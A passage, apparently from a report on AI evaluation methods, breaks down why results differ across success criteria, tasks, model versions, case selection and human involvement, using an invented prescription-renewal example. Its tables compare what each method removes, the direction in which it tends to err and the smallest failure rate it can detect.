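The gaps between methods have five main causes: the success bar, the tasks, the model version, the selection of cases and the involvement of people. A tester can separate them by changing one at a time. The scores in this example, for a prescription renewal system, are invented:

| Cause | Change from the row above | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | The vendor tests its newest model on fictional records, with a checklist for scoring | 95% |
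| Success bar | Pharmacists judge the same decisions | 90% |
| Tasks | Real requests replace the fictional ones | 82% |
| Model version | The hospital's older version replaces the newest | 78% |
| Selection of cases | Only stable patients on familiar drugs remain | 91% |
| Human involvement | A clinician corrects the decisions | 94% |

The vendor's 95% and the hospital's 94% measure very different things, and are close only because the effects of the changes between them happen to cancel out. Agreement between two methods can therefore mislead as easily as disagreement. The effect of each change may also depend on the order in which the changes are made, since a clinician would probably find more to correct if the difficult patients were still included.

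Some of the real comparisons isolate these causes better than others. METR's merge study and the Center for AI Safety's judge changed only how the same work was scored, so they are the clearest evidence about the effect of the bar for success. GPT-5.5's two scores are good evidence about the effect of the tasks, though the tools and graders also differed. Human involvement can move a result in either direction. Bean and colleagues found that it introduced problems that tests of the model alone had missed, while the skin doctors corrected about a third of their AI's errors.

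The effect of model version is harder to isolate because testers tend to improve their set-up whenever they test a new model. They would have to run an old model in the new set-up to separate the two effects. Selection is the hardest to correct afterwards because there is little record of the missing cases. Developers' withholding of tasks creates a problem similar to selective labels in bail decisions, and Utah's list of permitted drugs has a similar effect.

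### Comparing the methods

The table below compares what each method removes and what it can detect. The last column uses the rule of three to give the failure rate at which a test has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

| Method | Removes legal restriction? | Removes non-use? | Removes delay? | Tends to err | Smallest failure rate it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed test | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access before release | Too high for live work; too low with poor elicitation | 1 in 333 with 1,000 tasks |
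| Experiment with people | Usually | Only with a correction for uptake | No | Too low for a strong AI alone; too high if people supply a missing skill | 1 in 245 with 736 decisions |
| Past cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access before release | Too high if records are tidier than live cases; either way if outcomes are missing | 1 in 630 with 1,891 cases |
| Silent trial | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too low if staff prevent the harm that the system predicts | 1 in 4,300 with 13,000 reviewed cases |
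| Licensed operation | Only for permitted cases | Only among people who choose the service | No | Too high for excluded cases | 1 in 83 with 250 renewals; 1 per 42 million miles with 127 million miles |
| Rating | In principle | In principle | In principle | Unknown | None |
| Usage record | No | No | No | Usually too low | None without linked outcomes |

Most of the table's cells on legal restriction and non-use are based on reasoning about how each method works. The "in principle" entry for ratings is based partly on evidence, since Dominski and colleagues' instructions allowed legal limits to affect a score that was meant to exclude them. There is also evidence that experiments don't remove delay, because newer models had already overtaken the ones tested in the biology and developer trials by the time the results were reported.

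Evidence supports several of the cells on the direction of error. METR's maintainers showed that scores on constructed tests can be too high, and AISI's longer runs showed that they can be too low. The results from Goh and colleagues' physicians and the later meta-analyses support the claim that experiments with people understate what a strong AI can do. The kidney-scan model supports the claim about tidy records. Clinics were still rarely using eye screening years after its authorisation, which is one documented case of use falling far short of capability, but the word "usually" in that cell is a judgement. The cells for silent trials and licensed operation rest on reasoning. Nobody has published results for Utah's system on the drugs that the state excluded, so the size of any drop in performance is unknown.

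The last column is calculated from sample sizes in earlier examples and studies. It is optimistic because it assumes that cases are independent and that the reference standard identifies every failure without false alarms. In the experiment behind the 736 decisions, each doctor made several decisions, so the true limit is worse than 1 in 245. In the bail data, many defendants have no outcome to check.
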